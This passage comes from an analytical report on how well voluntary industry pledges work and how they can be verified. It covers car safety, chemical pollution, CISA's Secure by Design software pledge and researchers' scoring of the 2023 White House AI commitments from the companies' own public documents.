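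These events allow a rough check on how much time the pledge saved. The petitioners' comparison was unfair because they compared the time needed to write a rule with the time the pledge needed to take full effect, leaving out the years that carmakers get to comply with a rule. NHTSA finished the 2024 rule two and a half years after the act, faster than the Secretary's estimate, but then allowed more than five years for compliance. Had the agency started when the petition arrived in January 2016 and kept to the same schedule, AEB would have become compulsory in about November 2023. The pledge's last production year for lighter vehicles ended that August, so the pledge would have saved less than three months. With the proposed two-year delay included, it would have saved a little over two years.

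Both results are below NHTSA's estimate of as many as three years, although the calculation is crude. A rule written in 2016 would probably have been less strict than the 2024 rule and so given automakers less time to comply, but the technology was also less mature then. In its refusal, NHTSA wrote that rules often take six to ten years to reach all new vehicles. Six to ten years from the petition would have been between 2022 and 2026, and at the early end of that range a rule would have worked faster than the pledge. If the pledge saved less than three years, it also prevented fewer crashes than IIHS forecast.

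The petitioners were wrong about some of the dangers, since no carmaker abandoned the pledge and the technology kept developing. But they had good reason to doubt that the pledge would do as much as a rule. In 2026 NHTSA still expected stricter requirements to prevent more crashes. A rule based on the 2016 tests might not have prevented all of those crashes, but it would have given the agency a binding standard to tighten.

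The pledge may also have delayed a binding standard, because NHTSA gave it as a reason for refusing the petition. If the agency had started a rule in January 2017 and taken as long as it did after 2021, a standard would have applied from late 2024, about five years before the current deadline. It is doubtful that the agency would have started one, because it had other reasons to refuse, and the new administration that took office two days after the date of the refusal might have dropped the work. A binding deadline can also be postponed, as the 2026 proposal shows.

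### Responsible Care and the companies outside it

Pollution programmes are easier to study than the braking pledge. Many companies never joined them, and since 1987 the EPA has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from individual factories. The law requires these reports from members and non-members alike, so researchers can compare the two groups.

Researchers have examined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme especially closely. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created it in 1989 after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes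 specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

The association asked each company for a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive, and required no outside check. Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any for this when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

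King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. To account for how harmful each chemical is, the researchers weighted it by the smallest spill that companies must legally report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

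Members polluted more than comparable firms at the start and then improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions. But after 1990 the rest of the industry began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

Joining did not necessarily make companies worse. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test had little data because it relies on firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others did at the start. The programme could also have helped the industry by drawing public attention to companies outside it, in which case comparing members with those companies understates its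 benefit. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, using influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure may force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining the Responsible Care programme cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to be in the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By using only this part of the variation in membership, the researchers can estimate how membership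 affects a plant whose own circumstances did not drive the decision to join.

On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining cancelled out nearly four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper for a company to clean up another, though Dow's engineers, for instance, might reuse in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the analysis and no average difference in the rest. None of these estimates shows that membership made plants cut pollution faster on average.

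King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones, so a company with a poor record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and face less pressure to improve. After an accident, it could also cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. This explanation fits the finding that dirtier firms were more likely to join, but neither study observed managers reasoning this way.

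### The disputed success of 33/50

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had a numerical target. In 1991 the agency began writing to chief executives, asking them to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. The EPA reported that the country had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

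The target was national, so no company had to promise a particular cut. Companies could also drop out without penalty. Reductions made between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed, counted towards the goal, which made it easier to meet. Coglianese and Nash review several attempts to separate the programme's effect from other causes. Khanna and Damon credited it with a 28 percent reduction in members' releases over its first three years. Innes and Sam also found reductions, but mostly in 1991 and 1992. Vidovic and Khanna concluded that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme began and joined to take credit for them. Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when she left out two ozone-depleting substances, which firms had to phase out anyway under rules that followed from the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty.

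In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared factories that had made their own commitments to the EPA with factories that had not, all within companies that had joined the programme. Releases fell among the 2,034 factories, which belonged to 197 companies, but a factory's own commitment made no difference. This is limited evidence against the programme, because the study tests only whether a factory's promise added anything to its parent company's. If the parent's promise led all its factories to cut pollution, the comparison would show no effect. Bi and Khanna, who also included factories of companies that had never joined, found a significant reduction.

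Later research by Ruohao Zhang and Neha Khanna may explain some of the disagreement, because an average over all plants can hide an effect limited to one group. They used 39,201 yearly observations of 8,670 plants in 11 industries, according to Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*. On average, participants and non-participants did not differ much. But the biggest polluters in the programme cut their emissions compared with similar plants outside it, while smaller polluters did not, and some increased theirs. The researchers think the big polluters expected journalists and campaigners to check on them, whereas the small ones could join, gain some goodwill and escape notice.

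The threat of regulation can also prompt companies to act. Before it launched 33/50, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals under the Clean Air Act. Companies that joined could make cuts in their own way and at their own pace before the rules arrived. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when backed by such a threat, and that even then their effects tend to be small. When a programme's members expect a law, some of the pledge's apparent effect is due to that expectation.

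### Whether outside certification changed the results

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects its members' plants. The institute had twice given its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A chemical company that neglected Responsible Care could at worst lose its membership.

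The industry responded to the criticism by saying that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

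The pollution studies cover only years when companies assessed themselves, so they cannot show whether members did better afterwards. King and Lenox's figures end in 1996, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's end in 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger likewise limit their warning to programmes modelled on Responsible Care before 2002 and to industries without independent certification.

Evidence from other programmes suggests that outside checks help. ISO 14001 is an international standard under which a company sets its own environmental goals, tracks its progress and can have an independent body certify its system. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that companies adopting the standard were already cleaner than average and improved further afterwards. In Responsible Care, by contrast, dirtier firms joined and then lagged. The gains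 from ISO 14001 can be small, however. In one study that Coglianese and Nash describe, certified facilities spent on average only a week less out of compliance with the law than others.

Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined the results of 103 studies covering 23 programmes. They found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental performance. A pooled analysis is better evidence about programme design than any single case, since most studies cover only one programme and cannot compare designs. But programmes with strict rules may also attract more committed companies or operate where regulators are stronger, so certification may explain only part of the improvement.

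Mexico's Clean Industry Program shows how hard it is to measure the effect of an audit. Companies hired outside auditors to find breaches of environmental law, agreed a plan to correct them and then received a certificate that spared them inspections for two years. After those two years, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined. Because the programme had attracted larger and dirtier plants that regulators had fined before, this could mean either that the audits achieved nothing or that they brought some of the worst offenders up to the general standard.

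### What carries over to technology pledges

The chemical industry's record is a reason to doubt pledges that resemble the early Responsible Care, which had vague duties, self-assessment and no penalty. It is a poor guide to the braking pledge, which gave each carmaker a numerical target, a deadline and an annual listing in a public table. 33/50 is a closer parallel, although its target was national rather than set for each company.

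Companies' incentives also differ. A factory that cuts its emissions mainly benefits its neighbours, whereas a carmaker can advertise automatic braking and earn better ratings for it. These rewards make a car safety pledge easier to keep, but they also make it more likely that carmakers would have acted without one, so compliance can be high even when the pledge itself changed little.

The threat of regulation is probably the factor most relevant to other pledges. The carmakers finalized their pledge while the petition for a rule was pending, and the petitioners accused NHTSA of negotiating privately with the carmakers to avoid one. If the threat encouraged the carmakers to sign, the petition contributed to the pledge even though NHTSA refused it.

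The method of comparison is much harder to apply in other industries. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law made every large chemical plant report its releases, and they thought similar research would be "almost impossible" in many other industries. The Secure by Design software pledge has one advantage over the braking pledge, since many software makers never signed it and could serve as a comparison group. But researchers would still need a measure of security that doesn't get worse when a company discloses more of its flaws. The 2026 White House accord on AI has six signatories, too few for this kind of statistical comparison even if every AI company published the same figures.

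## Promises of effort and the Secure by Design software pledge

The carmakers promised a result, automatic braking on 95 percent of their vehicles. In many other pledges, companies promise effort: they will work towards a goal but don't guarantee that they will reach it.

Suppose a software company promises that 90 percent of its customers' accounts will use a second login step by next May. If the figure in May is 80 percent, the company has broken its promise, however hard it worked. If it promised only to work towards 90 percent, a figure of 80 percent doesn't prove that it broke its promise, because it may have tried and failed. It could even break that promise with a figure of 95 percent, if it did nothing and customers enabled the step on their own. To prove that a company broke a promise of effort, outsiders need evidence of what it did or neglected to do, such as budgets, staffing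 and internal plans, which companies seldom publish.

Some reasons for promising only effort are legitimate. A software maker can offer a security update and urge customers to install it, but on many products the customer decides whether to do so. If a pledge required guaranteed results from hundreds of very different companies, few might sign.

### What the software makers promised

CISA's Secure by Design pledge of May 2024 is mostly a promise of effort. Each signatory promises "a good-faith effort to work towards" seven goals over the year after it signs. The pledge covers enterprise software, meaning products and online services for organisations. It doesn't cover consumer products or physical devices, though companies may report on those too.

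| Goal | Evidence that would show progress | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication | Share of users who have it switched on, over time | Only if the company publishes it |
| Fewer default passwords | Number of products that still have them | Product by product, with access to each |
| Fewer vulnerabilities of whole types | Causes of the company's published flaws, over time | Partly, from public records |
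| More customers installing security patches | Share of users on each version of a product | Mostly only if the company publishes it |
| A policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws | The policy itself | Yes |
| Complete and timely vulnerability records | The contents and dates of each record | Yes, for flaws the company has made public |
| Better evidence of intrusions for customers | Which activity logs come with the basic product | Yes, from customers and product documents |

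CISA lets each company decide how to pursue a goal and how to demonstrate "measurable progress". A company can act on all its products, or start with a few and publish a plan for the rest. For the third goal, it also chooses which type of vulnerability to reduce. A company that already meets a goal when it signs only has to describe publicly how it does so.

The fifth goal is close to a promise of a result. Within a year, the company is to publish a policy that authorises members of the public to test its products, promises not to sue people who do so in good faith, and gives them a way to report what they find. Publishing the policy is within the company's control, so a company that hasn't done so after a year would find it hard to claim that it tried.

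Under the pledge, a company that makes measurable progress "should publicly document" it within the year. One that makes no measurable progress is only "encouraged" to tell CISA what it tried and what got in the way, and to publish its approach. A company could therefore try, make no progress, publish nothing and still keep its promise. Outsiders don't know whether a silent company had progress to report, so they can't tell whether it broke the reporting rules.

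### How CISA followed up

Six months after the launch, Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the programme, described the agency's monthly meetings with companies in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. Companies, usually two at a time, presented their progress to about 150 people under the Chatham House rule, which forbids revealing who said what. This probably made the companies more candid, but it gave the public no evidence of their progress.

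CISA was also collecting its own data from public testing policies and vulnerability records. For goals with no single source of data, such as default passwords, it relied on what companies published. Cable said the agency intended to publish reports combining both kinds of evidence.

Cable did not expect CISA to remove companies that fell behind, because customers and the public should be able to see who had followed through. The agency was building a web page of links to progress reports, and a company that had posted nothing a year after signing would stand out. CISA also wanted a civil-society organisation to judge progress independently. Cable said this was mainly a matter of principle rather than staffing, because the agency should not be "both the convener and the arbiter".

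In June 2025, CISA's page of progress reports linked to material from ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Beyond Identity, Chainguard, Citrix's parent Cloud Software Group, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft, Rubrik, Snowflake and Versasec. About 300 firms had signed by that April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), so about one in thirty had a linked report. Many of the others still had months left in their pledge year, but the year had ended in May for the 68 companies that signed at the launch. Even if all ten companies were among those 68, the page covered only 15 percent of them.

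The number of signatories kept growing, reaching 199 by September 2024 (Cobb, 2024, *CISA's Secure By Design*) and 267 that November (CISA, *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*). By July 2026 it was 367, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), an article by Bright Defense, a firm that helps businesses vet their software suppliers.

But the page of links was a poor guide to who had reported. Cable had counted about 15 concrete reports by late October 2024, though some may have come from the same company. Google, Tenable and Trend Micro had all shared their progress by then, according to a summary of Ellis in *Secure by design from pledge to practice*, but none was on the page in June 2025. A company missing from the page may still have reported its progress, which undermines Cable's plan to rely on the gaps to show who had not.

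A listing also did not mean that a company had reported on all seven goals. All three of the AWS links were about login security, and one of Snowflake's links led to an announcement of a change planned for that November. CISA also states in a disclaimer that a company's presence on the page does not mean the agency is attesting to the security of that company's products.

Even the full reports are hard to compare because they have no common format. Bright Defense points out that two signatories may measure from different starting points and include different products. A single company's statements can also be hard to reconcile. In late 2024, Sophos said it had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025, it said it had made progress on all seven but had not fully realised every one. Both statements may be true, since Sophos had set itself further tasks, but they can't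 be checked against the pledge because it doesn't define when a goal has been met.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the two officials in charge of Secure by Design, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the government under the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Companies had been urging CISA to scale back the campaign, according to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025). CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, said the agency's approaches would "evolve" but that it still urged companies to build secure products, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Secure by Design initiative leaders resign*.

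CISA kept the pledge open, and companies kept joining, though much more slowly than in the first six months. Cable had said that officials planned to add requirements in the second year, such as eliminating certain bad practices, but in July 2026 the pledge still had the same seven goals. There is also no sign of the public progress reports or the independent tracker. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that the agency was still recovering from major staff cuts in October 2026.

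Lord and Zabierek have since moved the work outside government. In November 2026 they launched a non-profit, the Software Safety Institute, which aims to "measure the state of software security" and change the incentives of software makers. It could become the independent tracker that CISA wanted. But in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026), they appeal for money and partners and do not mention scoring the companies that signed the pledge.

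### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a user to prove their identity with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. It protects an account even if someone steals the password. The most direct proof of progress would be a rise in the share of users who have MFA switched on, measured the same way before the company signed the pledge and a year later.

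CISA suggests that companies publish this figure over time, with separate numbers for ordinary users and administrators and for each type of MFA. Some types are much better than others at resisting phishing, in which an attacker tricks the user into handing over login details. Without the breakdown, a company could move many users to codes sent by text message and report a large increase while its administrators remained easy targets.

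Few of the published figures come close to this. AWS said that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time since April 2024, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*. The number is large, but it can't be interpreted without knowing how many customers lacked MFA in April. It would be about 70 percent of one million such customers, but only about 7 percent of ten million. The count also starts before AWS signed the pledge in May.

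Okta, which sells login systems to other companies, said that 91 percent of administrative users had MFA and that it wanted all administrators of its Workforce product to use MFA. Showing progress would require a second figure, such as one from a year later. Okta's target of 100 percent also went beyond the pledge, which did not require companies to achieve a particular result.

CISA also accepts changes to the product as progress, and outsiders can check these more easily. In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring MFA for its Azure, Entra and Intune cloud services, which a customer can test by trying to log in without it. If a service refuses every login without MFA, the adoption rate hardly matters. A company that imposes such a rule has done more than one that shows reminders. But if the rule has exceptions or is phased in, outsiders again need the company's figures to know how many accounts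 it protects.

Sophos already required MFA for all its users before the pledge began, so it could truthfully report full success on this goal even though the pledge hadn't caused it.

### Vulnerability records

There is much better public evidence for the goal on vulnerability records. An authorised organisation can assign a number to a security flaw found in a product and publish a short record of it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). By October 2025, 480 organisations could issue these records, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025). Many are software makers that issue records for their own products.

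Under the pledge, every record of a flaw in a company's products should include a code, known as a CWE, for the type of mistake behind the flaw. It should also include a standard product name, known as a CPE, so that a customer's security software can automatically match the flaw to the programs the customer runs. The company should promptly publish records for at least all critical or high-impact flaws that customers must patch or that attackers are already exploiting.

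A researcher could measure progress on the first part by calculating the share of each signatory's records that contain both codes, before and after it signed, and comparing it with the share for companies that never signed. The whole catalogue is free to download, and its records include publication dates. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) used an October 2026 copy with 397,187 published records, and its rules for assigning records to companies would also work for the pledge.

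The closest published measurement is the CNA Scorecard, a website by Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, which is a signatory of the pledge. It grades organisations on how completely they fill in their records from the past six months, and in August 2025 it covered more than 23,000 records. *New CNA Scorecard Tool Ranks CVE Data Quality Across the Ecosystem* (Gooding, 2025) reports an average score of 89.8 percent for the type of mistake but only 2.1 percent for the product name, so hardly any organisations were supplying the product code. These averages combine signatories with everyone else, so they cannot show what the pledge changed.

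The scorecard also casts some doubt on Okta's claim to have met the goal. In late 2024 the company listed complete vulnerability records among the three goals it had finished. The following August it was one of five top scorers, all with exactly 90 percent. Another of the five, a small issuer called Harborist, had perfect marks in everything except product names, where it scored zero. Okta's identical total suggests it was leaving out product names too. If so, it had met only half of the requirement, although it had still done better than most of the industry.

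The 2.1 percent figure may be too low. According to Energy Central, the five or six largest issuers add product names, at least for their own products, but most of the others don't. An average that weights all issuers equally, regardless of size, would hide this. The record format also lets issuers identify a product in several places, so an automated count can miss some of them, as Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security explained at the CVE Program workshop.

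Companies had an excuse for leaving out the product names. For years, staff at the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, added them after publication, and many issuers came to rely on this. Then the database fell behind. The catalogue's own rules didn't require the names, and even the broker, which had written the goal, put less weight on that half of it. Cable said in 2024 that the type of mistake was "by far the highest-priority area" and that standards for identifying software needed work.

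The problem has persisted beyond the pledge's first two years. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the catalogue. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lacked a machine-readable product name, and that nothing in the plan would change this. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck said that many of the plan's suggested measures of success could already be calculated but "simply aren't shared publicly" (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Lord and Zabierek now argue that nobody is accountable for the quality of a record when an issuer creates it.

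The pledge asks for accurate codes, and a complete record can still contain wrong ones. NIST checks some issuers' work by choosing its own code for the same flaw. In July 2026, it agreed with 25 of 42 codes from VulnCheck, according to NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026). In some of the disagreements, NIST only preferred a more specific code, while in others it identified a different type of mistake. VulnCheck was not on CISA's list of signatories in late 2024, but the same check on signatories would show how carefully they choose their codes.

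Outsiders know least about flaws that are never recorded. If a company finds a serious flaw and quietly fixes it in the next update, the flaw does not appear in the catalogue, and the company's published records can still all be perfect. Researchers can catch the omission only if they find the flaw independently, attackers exploit it or someone at the company discloses it. Even when a flaw is known, it is not always clear whether the pledge covers it, because experts disagree about severity. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw that an issuer and the national database rated at different severity levels, and reports that Microsoft gave different scores to flaws with identical descriptions.

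### Whether a loose pledge speeds up improvement

Cable defended the pledge by saying it let companies make "incremental security improvements at a greater speed" than before. CISA never expected them to transform themselves in a year. Signatories range from tiny start-ups to the largest cloud providers, so a target that challenged one might be trivial or impossible for another. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly, then CISA's director, compared software to cars before seat belts and argued that each new signatory helps raise the standard for the whole industry.

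There is some evidence that the pledge has changed what companies do. Okta said the pledge had led it to find exceptions to its security defaults, which it planned to close. Since signing, Fortinet has turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices, and it says customers now install more patches as a result. Microsoft went beyond the pledge in June 2024 when it started publishing records for critical flaws in its cloud services, even though customers don't have to do anything to fix them.

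But CISA has not published the comparison needed to support the claim about speed. Several of the companies that reported success had done much of the work before they signed. Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords and published a testing policy. AWS said it was "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed, and Microsoft had been publishing the types of mistake behind its flaws since January 2024. The improvements after signing may also have had other causes, such as Microsoft's security programme, which the company began after severe criticism of its failures.

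ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* reported that critics objected from the start that CISA could do little if a company worked only on the goals it liked. A commentator in ISMS.online's *Why vendors may struggle to maintain secure by design momentum* complained that the pledge had no mechanism to make companies deliver. Casey Ellis, whose company Bugcrowd signed the pledge, praised the idea but thought it had had limited effect after six months because some signatories were not open or accountable.

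The critics have the stronger argument on verification. CISA could have kept its flexible goals and still required every company to report the same few figures each year, including companies that had made no progress. A small firm could have reported a low figure without breaking its promise, and customers could have seen whether that figure was rising.

A numerical target alone would not have been enough to make the pledge verifiable, however. In 2023 Microsoft promised to halve the time it takes to fix vulnerabilities in its cloud services. That promise specifies a result and is far more precise than anything in the pledge, but customers can't see when Microsoft discovers a flaw in its own cloud or when it finishes the repair. They have to take Microsoft's word unless it publishes those times and lets someone check them.

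Some of CISA's seven goals could also have been promises of results from the beginning. Promising effort is reasonable for MFA use and the speed of patching, because both depend partly on customers. But the manufacturer alone decides whether a product ships with a default password, whether a testing policy exists and whether a vulnerability record is complete. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act bans default passwords on smart devices, which CISA's pledge does not cover. CISA could have asked software makers for a firm date after which no new product would have a default password, and anyone who bought one could have checked.

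## Scoring companies from public documents and the 2023 White House AI commitments

In July 2023, leading AI companies made a pledge to the White House that included both promises to make an effort and promises to achieve results. The White House assigned no one to check whether they kept it. Wang and three other university researchers did the most thorough check, scoring all 16 companies that eventually signed on what the companies themselves had published. The scores are a good guide to what the companies disclosed, but a much weaker one to what they did.

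### What the companies promised

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

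The table summarises the eight commitments, based on the July text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The last two columns give the number of indicators Wang and colleagues made from each commitment and the 16 companies' average score on it.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 | 35% |
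| Information sharing | To join or set up a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | To store unreleased weights securely, limit access to them and watch for insider threats | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | To encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | To develop ways of telling when audio or images come from the company's AI | 4 | 92% |
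| Public reporting | To publish the abilities, limits, proper uses and safety results of significant new models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To advance safety research and privacy, protect children and empower trust and safety teams | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and education about AI | 3 | 35% |

Some of these promises, such as publishing a report on a new model, are easy to test. Others are so broad that almost any action could count as keeping them. For example, companies "commit generally" to protecting children but don't name any particular step.

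The text also omits things its purpose seems to require. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that it commits companies to red-teaming their models but doesn't explain how the results should affect the decision to release them. A company could discover that its model helped people make weapons, report this, and release the model anyway without breaking the commitment. They also noticed that the announcement referred broadly to helping users recognise AI-generated content, while the detailed text covers only audio and images. The pledge therefore did nothing about disinformation in AI-written text.

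Where the July version mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other best models available at the time. Few of the companies that signed in September were likely to build such a model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version they signed, instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. It also says that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in AI development, and they commit to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model.

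Neither version of the pledge includes a deadline, a designated party to track compliance or a request for progress reports. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House called the pledge a bridge to government action. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments.

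### How the researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 yes-or-no judgements. They took the wording of each indicator from the pledge, but the pledge seldom specifies how much a company has to do, so they also wrote criteria for awarding each point. For example, a company could earn the point for protecting children by working with an organisation such as Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse, but paying for outside research on the subject was not enough.

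The researchers used only evidence published by the companies themselves, and stopped collecting it at the end of 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and model cards (documents that describe a model's uses and limits), and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis because they considered it fairer for each company to control its own score by deciding what to publish. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

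Two of the researchers scored everything separately, giving a source and a quotation for each judgement. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 percent, and all four researchers settled the remaining 117 by discussion. They call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it looks, because two people who each answered yes to half the questions at random would agree about half the time.

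The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies publish. They refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so another team starting from the same pledge might well have reached different scores. But they published the reason for every score, so readers can check individual judgements.

### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent). Anthropic had 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. IBM was next with 53 percent, also the average for all 16 companies. Apple came last with four points (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

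Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, while those that signed in September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Having two more months to comply is unlikely to explain the gap.

Inflection, one of the July signatories, scored only 37 percent. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and took the top six places. Membership earned each of them two points for sharing information, which explains part of their lead over the other ten companies. Without those two indicators, the lead would shrink only from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

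The scores can't show what the pledge changed, because the researchers didn't score companies that never signed or the signatories' conduct before July 2023.

Third-party reporting, which mostly concerns bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), was one of the weakest areas. Half of the companies scored zero on it. This surprised the researchers, because a company that wants people to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

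Only the protection of model weights scored lower, with an average of 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent, but that figure includes three points that Palantir received automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without those points, the average is 17 percent. The higher figure also conflicts with their report that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The other five could then have had at most two of the three points each, for an average of no more than 21 percent.

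All 16 companies got the point for describing what their models can do, which they would presumably do anyway to sell the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### Two promises followed to their scores

The commitment on third-party reporting lets companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators, so a company needed to do both for full marks.

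Companies could earn one point for starting a bug bounty programme and another for adding AI to an existing one, although the commitment's wording implies that either is enough. Google extended its existing programme to attacks on generative AI and got one point. Inflection started a programme and invited security researchers to take part. It also got one point, and missed the other because it had no existing programme to extend. Eight of the 16 companies took at least one of the two options, so counting either as enough would raise the average for this commitment from 34 to 50 percent.

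The commitment on model weights includes a promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. The researchers gave a point for this only if they found public evidence that a company ran such a programme for its AI models or services. Anthropic got the point because its safety framework indicates that it has one. Meta did not, because it had stated only that it intended to introduce one. The researchers found no such evidence from OpenAI.

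IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell services that help customers detect insider threats. They probably use similar tools themselves, but all three scored zero because none clearly stated that it did so for its own AI. A company that logs every attempt to access its model weights but doesn't disclose this gets the same score as one that leaves them unguarded.

Small differences in phrasing could also change a score. Cohere said it limited access to "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools" to employees who needed it. The researchers gave it no point for restricting access to model weights, because it had not mentioned the weights. Anthropic did not get the point either, for a similar reason, but Google did, for access controls that admit only staff with a business need.

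### Points that took little or no action

Watermarking had by far the highest average score, at 92 percent, but half of the companies got full marks by default. The flagship products of Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI did not generate images or audio, so Wang and colleagues gave each company all four points, as many as Apple earned on the entire pledge.

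A company that makes no images can't break a promise to label them, but it hasn't done anything to keep the promise either. A score that combines it with companies that built working watermarks is hard to interpret. The researchers could have marked these indicators as not applicable and left them out of the calculation. If they are excluded, along with Palantir's three default points for model weights and one that Amazon received because its flagship models produced no audio, the companies earned just under half of the remaining points, compared with 53 percent in the published results.

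The companies that did produce images or audio still scored well, averaging about 84 percent. Google, for example, had developed SynthID, which watermarks AI-generated content and detects the watermark. The exception was Apple, which scored zero. It said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata (information stored in the file), but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

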